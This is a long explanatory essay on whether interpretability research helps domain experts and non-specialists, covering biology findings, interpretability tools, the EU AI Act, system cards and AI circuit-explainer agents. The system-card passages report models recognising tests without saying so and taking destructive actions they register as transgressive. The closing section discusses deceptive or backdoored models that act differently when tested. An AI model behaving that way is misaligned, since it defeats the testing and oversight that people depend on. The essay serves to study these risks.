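| Fragment length | 0.78 (0.56 to 0.95) |
| Methylation | 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79) |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 (0.31 to 0.78) |
| All three | 0.84 (0.66 to 0.97) |

A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Fragment length looks better than the established measures, but with only 25 people, the intervals overlap too much to confirm that it is. The researchers at the two companies interpreted the features themselves, and no laboratory experiment has confirmed that Alzheimer's changes fragment length. The researchers say the pattern might reflect how the samples were collected instead of the disease, and tests on larger groups are under way. Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, a page promoting the company's work, nevertheless calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such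 a model.

Cancer researchers already used fragment length, so anyone could have tried it on Alzheimer's without examining a model's internals. The features gave the researchers a reason to try it before the many other measurements they might have chosen. This is a modest benefit, but it could save years if the approach works reliably. The approach also produced a simple model that a physician could use directly, because it runs on named measurements.

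Protein research has produced many more candidate patterns. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) looked for motifs, short stretches of a protein that do a particular job. Biologists find motifs through slow experiments, and the main database lists only about 350. The researchers, who work in systems biology and biomedical informatics at Columbia University, trained a sparse autoencoder with 40,960 features on a model of protein sequences. They added a training term that encourages a feature to be active on neighbouring parts of a protein together.

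Across 270 known motifs, the feature that best located each motif had a median AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. About 6,000 other features were active on short stretches in the same way, and some may represent motifs that nobody has described. Many probably don't, since about 400 features respond almost exclusively to a single amino acid.

A feature's match with a known motif can also be misleading. One feature matched 17 different motifs, all at the same end of the protein, but did not help identify motifs elsewhere. It therefore seems to depend more on position than on any one function. A biologist who saw only one of these matches would probably have named the feature after that motif.

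Hou and colleagues also used existing laboratory measurements to select 1,404 features related to how stably a protein folds. On proteins they had held back, predictions from these features had a median correlation of 0.61 with measured stability, compared with about 0.43 for the original model. The original model had not been adjusted to predict stability, so any method that used the measurements would be expected to produce some of that gain. The researchers also designed new proteins to be more stable, but evaluated them only on a computer.

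Other scientists can sometimes check a feature. Goodfire and the Arc Institute broke down the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, into features. One appeared to detect prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested that feature on more genomes. In some it was active in the right places, but in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the feature averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2. This test was possible because prophages were already known. A biologist searching for something unknown would have no benchmark to show that a feature works in only some species.

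Because there are so many features to examine, researchers increasingly use language models to interpret them. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 protein features described by GPT-5 agents, including 2,984 for places where other molecules bind. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structures, turns each proposed label into a testable prediction. This should catch many bad labels with little effort. But a language model describes features in terms it has learned from existing biology, and may well give familiar names to features that don't fit that biology.

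### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) think that using familiar names for a model's concepts is a problem. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to match. In 2017, OpenAI found a single number in a network's activations that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word, such as "sentiment<sub>M</sub>", to remind people that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in unknown ways.

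A good new word would also have a useful level of detail. A full description of a network's calculations is too specific to reuse, while a remark such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague to help anyone predict a move. Chess players already have words between these extremes, such as "fork" and "pin", which let them discuss complicated positions quickly.

To show how this might work, the researchers added words to Gemma, a language model from Google. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers created an embedding for a new word, put the word into ordinary instructions, and adjusted only that embedding until the model favoured the desired responses over the others. The rest of the model stayed the same, so it behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't include the new word.

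Two of the new words were used to teach Gemma human concepts. One made it much better at writing answers of a requested length, and the other made its answers more varied. Without the second word, Gemma nearly always produced 5 or 7 when prompted to guess a number from 1 to 9, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. With the word, its guesses included the number far more often.

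A third word, "good<sub>M</sub>", was meant to convey a concept from the model to people. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained the word on the difference between those it scored high and low. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good<sub>M</sub>", Gemma refused to give one and warned about hazardous ingredients. A reader could infer that Gemma rates refusals as bad answers, and refusals were indeed often among its lowest-scoring responses. But the effect on the scores was small, with answers averaging 3.8 out of 5 when the researchers asked for extremely good<sub>M</sub> ones and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The experiment had no human learners, so it doesn't show that a new word teaches people anything.

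One objection to coining new terms is that a longer description in existing words can always replace them. Hewitt and colleagues reply that life would be difficult if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. That is a good argument for naming a concept people already have, but a weaker one for thinking that a name helps them acquire it. The grandmasters improved without any names, and the Alzheimer's result is about fragment length, which needed no new word. An experiment could test whether names help by giving two groups of experts the same examples of a concept and telling only one group its name.

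The model itself could also explain the new word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the model what each one meant. To check a description, they put it into a prompt in place of the word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. To people, some of the terms that emerged seem unrelated, but they have similar effects on the model. The researchers call these "machine-only synonyms". A description can therefore pass the test without teaching a person anything.

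Some machine concepts may be beyond people, however well they are explained. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best what they can nearly do already and could manage with help. This is why the chess study recruited world champions. For the same reason, its results are weak evidence about ordinary players, and as models improve, fewer people may be close enough to learn from them. The filter for teachable concepts doesn't solve this, because the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same kind of network as its teacher.

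Understanding an idea may not be enough to use it. In AlphaZero's game, provoking a pawn before retreating the bishop works because of a queen sacrifice four moves later. A player who learned the general idea but could not calculate the sacrifice would often waste a move. Similarly, a radiologist might learn that a certain combination of hundreds of faint textures predicts disease, and even have a word for it, but still need the model to detect it.

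## What people without machine-learning training do with mechanistic tools

Researchers, not the grandmasters, examined AlphaZero's network. In a few recent experiments, non-specialists have used mechanistic tools themselves. Most were members of the public recruited online for an hour or less, and none of the experiments tested whether a professional could use a tool to catch a model's error. The experiments do show where beginners get stuck and how a display of a model's internals affects what people believe about the model.

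### Philosophy students with a logit lens

Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students worked through a tutorial on the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, and then tried it on their own questions.

Nine of the ten people who completed this exercise found signs of something interesting. One student tested whether gender stereotypes appear in a model's middle layers by entering "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

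This is intriguing, but it comes from one prompt. "Steward" could be the start of "stewardess", which would suggest a stereotype, or just a word that often appears near "pilot". To find out, the student would have to try many occupations, with and without the gendered pairs. The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions", and others also struggled to turn a single observation into an experiment, including one who produced more graphs than they could look at.

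The students also faced practical barriers. They had to write Python code, and ten of the 13 were at most slightly familiar with heatmaps, the usual way to display the lens's results. Several either had no view on whether the technique was reliable or trusted it because of the people running the workshop.

PatchLens lets people run experiments without writing code. It displays the model as a grid of words, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. A user clicks a cell to read it, and drags it onto a second grid to perform activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. But each experiment patches one layer and one position for one pair of prompts, so the tool doesn't solve the students' main problem of how to reach a general conclusion.

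### PatchLens compared with a conventional tutorial

Lincroft and colleagues then recruited 61 people online who had no formal background in AI but were at least moderately interested in it. They randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive tutorial on how language models are built. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how these models produce text. Someone guessing would get about three right.

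| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Mentioned trouble using the interface | 35% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 10% | 45% |

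The knowledge scores don't show which tool teaches more. PatchLens users scored 1.22 points lower than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 points lower to 0.34 points higher. A quarter of the gap comes from one question that used the term "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial never teaches. The Transformer Explainer group also began with more interest in learning about AI. Nobody took the test beforehand, and there was no group without a tool, so the experiment can't show how much either tool taught.

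PatchLens users rated their understanding about as highly as the other group did, but they answered 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 67%. Manipulating a model's internals might make people overestimate how well they understand it, as happened to some of the data scientists who used SHAP. The topics on which PatchLens users scored lowest included two that matter to anyone checking a model's answers: a confident model can be wrong, and a model generates its answers instead of looking them up.

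The sample is too small to establish any of this. Neither the difference in scores nor the difference in ratings was statistically significant, and 15 of the 61 participants gave themselves the same rating on all nine topics. The ratings and scores also can't be compared exactly, because someone who rates their understanding 3 out of 5 isn't predicting that they will get half the questions right. In both groups, though, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher.

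The difference in prompts is much clearer. PatchLens users wrote 78 prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. Many PatchLens users borrowed the form of a tutorial prompt and changed the content. For example, the tutorial uses "Earlier I told you my favorite color. My favorite color is" to show that a model has only the information in its prompt. One participant then tried "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday".

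The tools' design probably explains much of this difference. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests that people try their own, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. Still, the result suggests that beginners will investigate their own questions if a tool first shows them an example of a good one. This is encouraging for domain experts, who may have questions about their field that no tool designer would think of.

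Interpreting the answers is harder. One participant spent a long time on patching and concluded, "I don't think I got it to work". Lincroft and colleagues point out that when a patch changes nothing, a researcher learns that the relevant information is probably elsewhere. A beginner can't tell whether that is the reason, or whether the prompt was badly chosen or the tool is broken. PatchLens scored 59 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, up from 52 in an earlier pilot with ten philosophy students but below the usual benchmark of 68. Transformer Explainer also scored below 68.

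People who learn how a model works may not use it any better. Lincroft and colleagues cite two studies of short AI courses that had conflicting results. In one, by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru, an explanation of how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and it made them ignore more of the right ones. In the other, a two-hour workshop made people better at judging a model's responses.

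### Computing a chatbot's traits from its activations

PatchLens requires its users to run experiments, whereas *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested a display that people only have to read. In the study, 80 people recruited online each wrote a system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour) for an emotional-support chatbot. Before chatting with it, 42 saw a circular chart of the traits it was likely to show, such as empathy or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

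The chart was based on trait vectors, which are directions in the activations of the model behind the chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To build the vector for empathy, the researchers:

1. used Claude to write five pairs of instructions, each asking for compassion in one version and detachment in the other, and 40 situations to respond to, such as a friend losing a job;
2. ran Llama on every combination and saved its activations;
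3. used another language model to discard responses that didn't show the intended trait;
4. averaged the activations for the compassionate responses and for the detached ones, and subtracted the second average from the first.

The result is the vector *v*. To score a new system prompt, they took the activation *a* at its last token and measured how far it extends in the direction of *v*:

score = (*a* · *v*) ÷ ‖*v*‖²

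For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, which average (5, 6) for compassionate responses and (2, 2) for detached ones. Then *v* is (3, 4), and ‖*v*‖² is 9 + 16 = 25. A system prompt with activation (3, 2) scores (3 × 3 + 2 × 4) ÷ 25 = 0.68. The researchers then divided each positive score by the highest score they could get from prompts designed to bring out the trait. If the highest score was 1.7, the chart would show this chatbot as 40% empathetic.

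But (3, 2) is much closer to the detached average than to the compassionate one. The detached average scores 0.56, so the chart would label even that "empathetic". The formula puts the two averages exactly 1 apart, but it doesn't guarantee that zero lies between them. Real activations may be less lopsided than these invented ones, but a chart that labels every positive score "empathetic" and every negative score "unempathetic" still depends heavily on where zero falls.

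The researchers checked the scores by having Claude write system prompts meant to express each trait at five levels. They then calculated *R*², the share of the variation in scores explained by a straight-line relationship with the intended level.

| Trait | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 0.34 |

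*R*² doesn't depend on where zero is, so this check can't detect a misplaced zero. It also compares the scores with what the system prompts were meant to ask for, not with what the chatbots said.

This affects the study's most striking result, that participants' predictions differed from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, honest and factual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and serious. If the scores are right, people are too optimistic about the chatbots they design. But participants gave one rating for each pair of opposites, such as honest and sycophantic, and Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting these ratings may have made the predictions look too extreme. Still, for every trait, people who predicted more of it tended to have prompts with higher scores.

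### More trust in similar chatbots

After chatting for up to ten minutes, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for the others (*p* = 0.042). This is weak evidence for Karny and colleagues' conclusion that the chart increased trust. The chart group's trust was already slightly higher at the start, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference in trust after the chat was also the only significant result among the ten questionnaire comparisons they list.

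If the chart did increase trust, the increase doesn't seem to have been warranted, because the final chatbots had similar trait scores in both groups. People who saw the chart wrote about as many versions of their prompts as the others (1.64 on average, compared with 1.58) and were no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour, but they rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. The chart measured hallucination less reliably than any other trait, and invented advice could harm someone seeking support.

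One participant, who had asked for truth and honesty in the system prompt, saw on the chart that the chatbot wasn't prioritising them and reported that "the bot presented false information". The chart may have been a useful warning, but with an *R*² of 0.34 for hallucination, this could easily have been a coincidence.

A simpler warning based on the model's confidence in its output might work better. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared this confidence with classifiers trained on the model's activations as ways to detect hallucinations. Confidence did better for all six models with more than 410 million parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the difference in AUC was 0.087. These classifiers differ from trait vectors, and the study did not include Llama, but its results are a reason to compare any display of internals with the model's confidence.

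### A chart that changes during the conversation

The same team ran a larger experiment, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), with 246 people recruited online. It used a larger Llama model and six traits, which did not include hallucination, and *R*² was at least 0.90 for all six. One group saw no chart, another saw a chart computed once from the system prompt, and a third saw a chart that changed after every message. Everyone chatted for ten minutes and then rated the chatbot's traits.

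People who saw a chart gave ratings about a third of a standard deviation closer to the activation scores than people who saw none, and the changing chart worked better than the fixed one. Only the people without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour.

However, the researchers judged participants' accuracy by how closely their ratings matched the scores on the chart. They argue that participants couldn't simply copy the answer, because the ratings were for the whole conversation. But anyone who roughly remembered the chart's changing scores would have done well, even if those scores had little to do with how the chatbot behaved.

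One participant asked a chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. The participant largely ignored the chart, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. The researchers counted the rating as a large error because the activation score for empathy was negative after every message, although they say the replies read as supportive.

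The model may have been in an uncaring state that its polite text hid, which is the kind of thing a mechanistic tool should reveal. Or the score may have been wrong. That would be the more reasonable conclusion if independent readers also found the replies kind and a negative score did not predict unkind replies later.

### Who usually takes part

Few mechanistic tools are designed for non-specialists. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, classified 11 interfaces to models' internals and found only three for everyday users. Two are the charts by Karny and colleagues, and the third is TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows people what a chatbot has inferred about their demographic characteristics and lets them change it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), which introduced TalkTuner, acknowledges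 that its participants were few and highly educated. Huang and colleagues also imagine a tool that would let recruiters test whether a model's assessment of a CV depends on the candidate's name or university, but nobody has built it.

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) is more typical of the other eight. It describes a system for finding the sparse autoencoder features that correspond to a concept. A user types in a concept, chooses a layer, browses a map of features, and then tests a promising feature by changing its strength while the model generates text.

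The 12 participants in its user study were computer science students who had all taken part in research on language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders. They spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a topic of their choice. Their average ratings were above 4 out of 5 on every question, including 4.33 for how easy the system was to learn. The study didn't compare the system with another tool, and the reported results are ratings and interview comments, which don't show how often participants found the right feature.

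Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not reflect the difficulties novices would face. Even the students in their study said that the system required some prior knowledge. One said that using it well depends on knowing that early layers tend to capture concrete patterns and later layers tend to capture abstract concepts. A doctor or lawyer would have no reason to know this.

In a demonstration of ConceptViz, an expert examined a feature labelled as references to plants and noticed that it also responded strongly to a text in which "plant" meant a factory. The expert found this because ConceptViz highlights texts that strongly activate a feature but don't fit its label. Domain experts might well be good at spotting such mismatches in their own fields, but the study did not include any domain experts.

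There appears to be no published experiment in which lawyers, teachers or financial analysts did their normal work with a mechanistic tool. The clinicians who predicted when search features would be active came fairly close, but they only read descriptions of the features. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) suggests that legal experts could check a model's features against their own reading of a passage. It studied the factors lawyers often use to analyse a case, which are recurring patterns of fact that help one side, such as a company having taken steps to keep its information secret. All 26 of its expert-defined factors could be predicted from the activations of three language models, often from one or a few features. But the study tested classifiers on controlled narratives, so it doesn't show whether the features would help a lawyer with a real case.

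Other studies measure how a tool feels to use. *DimSteer* (2026) had 16 people revise text either by giving a language model written instructions or by moving sliders that steer its style. It asked about effort, control and whether the sliders revealed options that people hadn't thought of.

### Testing whether a tool helps people catch errors

Barez and colleagues recommend two tasks that would be more informative. In one, people see a model's errors and try to identify the cause, with or without an explanation. In the other, they use an explanation to propose a fix. For example, researchers could give lawyers a contract summary that wrongly omits a penalty clause and test whether those with access to the model's features are better at working out why the model left it out.

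That would still test only whether lawyers can diagnose an error they already know about. At work, they first have to notice that something is wrong. The experiment should mix correct summaries with faulty ones and count how many of each the lawyers reject. It should also give another group the same amount of time to read the contracts without the tool, because exploring features takes time that lawyers could spend checking the text.

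An explanation also has to cover the model's mistakes. A circuit is a small part of a network meant to explain a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test it by disabling the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit can still do the task. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) instead compared circuits' answers with the full model's, separately for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. Many of the circuits closely matched the model's correct answers but failed to reproduce most of its errors. A lawyer who fully understood such a circuit might still not learn why the model got her case wrong.

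## Whether interpretability gives non-specialists oversight

Most people who depend on an AI model will never study its internals, but many have some power over how it is used. A doctor can reject an output, a hospital manager can refuse to buy the model, a regulator can order a company to withdraw it, and a citizen can contest a decision. Oversight means being able to notice that something is wrong and act on it. Interpretability might help these people directly, through explanations they read as they use a model. Otherwise they would have to rely on specialists to examine the internals, or on another AI to describe them in plain language.

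### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, relies partly on the person using the system. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and those in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, its deployer.

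| Article | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | Providers design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it | The same dates |
| 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people they affect | 2 August 2026 |

The later dates come from an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* still gives its original date. This fits the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which explains that provisions the amendment did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026.

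It is not yet clear how much anyone can do with Article 86. It covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Someone who is refused a loan today may therefore be unable to enforce her right under Article 86.

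The exemption also affects hospitals, because a company that begins selling a radiology model in July 2028 can keep selling the same design without meeting Articles 13 and 14. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will relax these duties for products that other EU laws already regulate as strictly. Article 86 does little for patients whose radiologist used such a model, because it doesn't cover medical devices that are high-risk only under Annex I.

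### Whether these duties call for mechanistic evidence

The European Commission's current text of *Article 13* requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe its ability to explain its output only "where applicable". The instructions must always give the system's level of accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. Orgad and colleagues therefore overstate the requirement when they write that the Act mandates explainability for high-risk systems. A provider could probably comply without explaining individual outputs, as long as deployers can interpret them and use them appropriately.

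Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, disregard its output and stay aware of the risk of overreliance, which the Act calls automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that this oversight is meant to deal with risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and risk management, are applied. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help people interpret an output.

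Article 14 doesn't specify what share of a model's errors people must catch. The clinicians were free to override the biased model but accepted its ratings despite seeing heatmaps of its reasoning, so being able to override a model is not enough. If a regulator gave staff a mix of right and wrong outputs and tested which ones they rejected, mechanistic explanations would help a provider pass only if they helped staff tell the two apart.

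The European Commission's text of *Article 86* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. A ruling under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law on personal data, suggests what courts may accept. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided that the customer was entitled to understand which personal data the system had used and how.

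The court held that merely handing over an algorithm would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. According to a commentary on cdbf.ch, a detailed description of every stage of the process would not be enough either. A full circuit diagram of the model would probably fail for the same reason. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can test this by changing the income on an application and rerunning the model, without examining its internals.

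*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, similarly argues that Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. A loan applicant who learns that €200 more income would have changed the decision can check whether the lender recorded her income correctly. But that wouldn't tell her whether the model had inferred her ethnicity from her surname. A specialist who examined the model's internals might notice this and suggest rerunning the application with a different name. If the result changed, the applicant could use that change as evidence, rather than the specialist's analysis of the internals.

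### What readers of a system card have to trust

AI companies publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. The best-known example of interpretability in a system card is probably the steering-vector audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Orgad and colleagues list it among work that is both concrete and validated. But the validation took place inside Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment without the model's weights.

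Later cards have gone further. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the model's internals that covers large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). In *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Yalvaçer describes how researchers searched the activations for signs that the model recognised a test but didn't mention it. They then suppressed those signals to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

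In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while it takes them. This matters to a company planning to use the model, because stating a rule more clearly may not help if the model already recognises that it is breaking the rule.

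However, "aware" is the researchers' interpretation of patterns in activations. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the methods used on Mythos Preview, lists sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Such labels can be wrong, as with the coffee feature that responded to coffins. The card's readers can't tell whether a feature is active because the model represents a command as wrong or only because it is handling a risky command.

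| Anthropic's conclusion | What an outsider can check | What an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when less aware of being tested | Whether the argument makes sense; how the released model behaves in other tests | That the researchers weakened only this awareness, and that they reported all the relevant results |
| Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive | Whether the released model takes such actions | That the researchers interpreted the activations correctly |

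Behaviour still matters a good deal to the specialists themselves. In a later card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The card also reports that tests by METR, an independent evaluator, were consistent with Anthropic's assessment of progress in AI research. These tests are useful outside evidence, but they don't confirm any claim about what happens inside a model.

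### How this differs from drug trials and financial audits

People routinely rely on conclusions they can't check. A patient takes a drug without reading the trial, and a shareholder relies on accounts that an auditor has signed. A drug trial measures whether patients get better, so the closest equivalent for a medical model is a trial that measures patients' outcomes, not an examination of the model's activations.

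A financial audit is a better comparison than a drug trial because a dishonest manager, unlike a drug, can know about the examination. Auditors therefore check invoices and bank statements instead of relying on what managers tell them. Specialists have a similar reason to examine the internals of a model that may recognise when it is being tested.

Even so, a feature's label lacks the agreed meaning of a bank statement, and no outside source can confirm it the way a bank can confirm a statement for an auditor. Auditors also work for separate firms, follow published standards and can be sued for negligence. Their independence is imperfect because their clients pay them, but in the system cards, the company that built the model also chose the methods, did the analysis and decided what to publish.

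Regulators may be able to narrow this gap. A&O Shearman describes new powers for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, including on-site inspections and fines. These powers apply to AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. An inspector might therefore see evidence that a hospital manager could not, though the AI Office would need people able to judge it.

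Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability for regulators by whether it makes governance more feasible, for example by making monitoring cheaper than a blunt measure such as pausing deployment. They also want non-experts to be able to understand the results. These aims can conflict, because a short statement that a model passed an internal audit is easy to understand but gives a regulator nothing to check.

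### AI agents that explain circuits

Specialists' time is scarce, so AI might do some of their work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents can explain a circuit that somebody has already located. They used 84 small networks trained to carry out known programs, such as sorting a list or tracking what fraction of the letters so far were "x". Because they knew each program, they could check the agents' explanations of all 163 components in the circuits.

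For each component, the agent:

1. wrote and ran code to observe the component's activations;
2. proposed what the component does;
3. tested the proposal by changing the component's activations, and tried again if the test refuted it, up to three proposals in all.

It then gave each component one of five roles and described what each component does and what task the whole circuit performs. The researchers also tried three of the language models on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model.

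| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component roles identified | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuit tasks identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Llama components described correctly | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Not tested |

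The agents did better than the 44% accuracy of always choosing the most common role, so they clearly learned something. But even the best agent's descriptions earned little more than half marks, counting the lower of two language models' grades. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed. Newer models would probably make fewer coding mistakes.

A good score on small networks may not carry over to a real model, which is worrying for anyone choosing an explainer by its record. Gemini was the best at identifying the tasks of the small circuits, but it got seven of the ten components in the Llama circuit wrong and another two only partly right. It often mistook signals that were merely correlated with the answer for causes. However, this was only one circuit.

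Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the small networks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without requiring it to follow their steps. It identified the circuits' tasks as often as their own agent did with the same language model, about 77% of the time. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from examples of inputs and outputs and never loaded the network. Someone who read only the final explanation could not tell which answers came from examining the network.

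The researchers conclude that the agents' immediate value is to help human researchers, who should be able to see any failed or incomplete experiments. That doesn't yet help non-specialists, who would not know how to interpret a failed experiment.

### Checking the translation

A hospital manager would also need someone to turn the components' roles into a statement about patients. Each step can introduce mistakes. If an explanation depends on ten component descriptions, and each has an independent 80% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 11% of the time. A fluent summary could hide these mistakes, because a language model can write a convincing explanation based on a wrong description.

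Researchers can check a translation with the counterfactual test. Someone who is told that a sepsis model relied mainly on age should be able to predict that changing the age will usually change the alarm. A person should make the prediction, because a language model might respond to "machine-only synonyms". Researchers could also adapt the randomisation test for heatmaps by giving the translator activations from a scrambled network. If it still produced the same sensible medical account, the account would reflect what the translator had already learned rather than the activations.

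The model could also explain itself. In 2025, Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, and colleagues argued for "agentic interpretability", in which a language model talks with a user, works out what the user understands, and adapts its teaching to help the user understand the model better. Unlike a fixed chart or circuit diagram, the model could respond to follow-up questions. A doctor could ask why it recommended a scan, say that she didn't follow the answer, and ask whether it would recommend the same for a younger patient.

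Kim and colleagues acknowledge that conversation with a model may be less complete than direct inspection. They consider it less suitable for high-stakes safety work with a model that might be deceptive, but more promising for learning from a cooperative one. Conversation is also hard to evaluate, because each person's questions change the explanation they receive.

Even a cooperative model can give a wrong account of its own reasoning, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1. A conversation might also reassure people more than a chart of a chatbot's traits, and even the chart may have raised trust without good reason. The doctor can still check some answers by running the case again with a younger patient. If the recommendation changes when the model predicted it wouldn't, she has evidence that the recommendation depends on age and that the model's explanations can be wrong. This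 check takes time but doesn't require access to the model's internals.

### What tests of behaviour can miss

Non-specialists might be safer because someone has looked inside a model, even if they can't read the evidence themselves. Tests can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding nothing (0.99999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.905), but a million users who each have one conversation would see about ten failures. After *n* tests without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*.

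More tests would reduce this uncertainty only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and a model that recognises tests could behave differently. Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment "cannot be fully established without interpretability", because it concerns a model's aims, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. They also doubt that testing alone can rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Testers would have to guess the trigger, but analysing the model's internals might reveal the behaviour without it.

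This is a strong argument that testing is insufficient, but it doesn't follow that interpretability can do what testing can't. Barez and colleagues agree that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive models, but add that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for such failures either.

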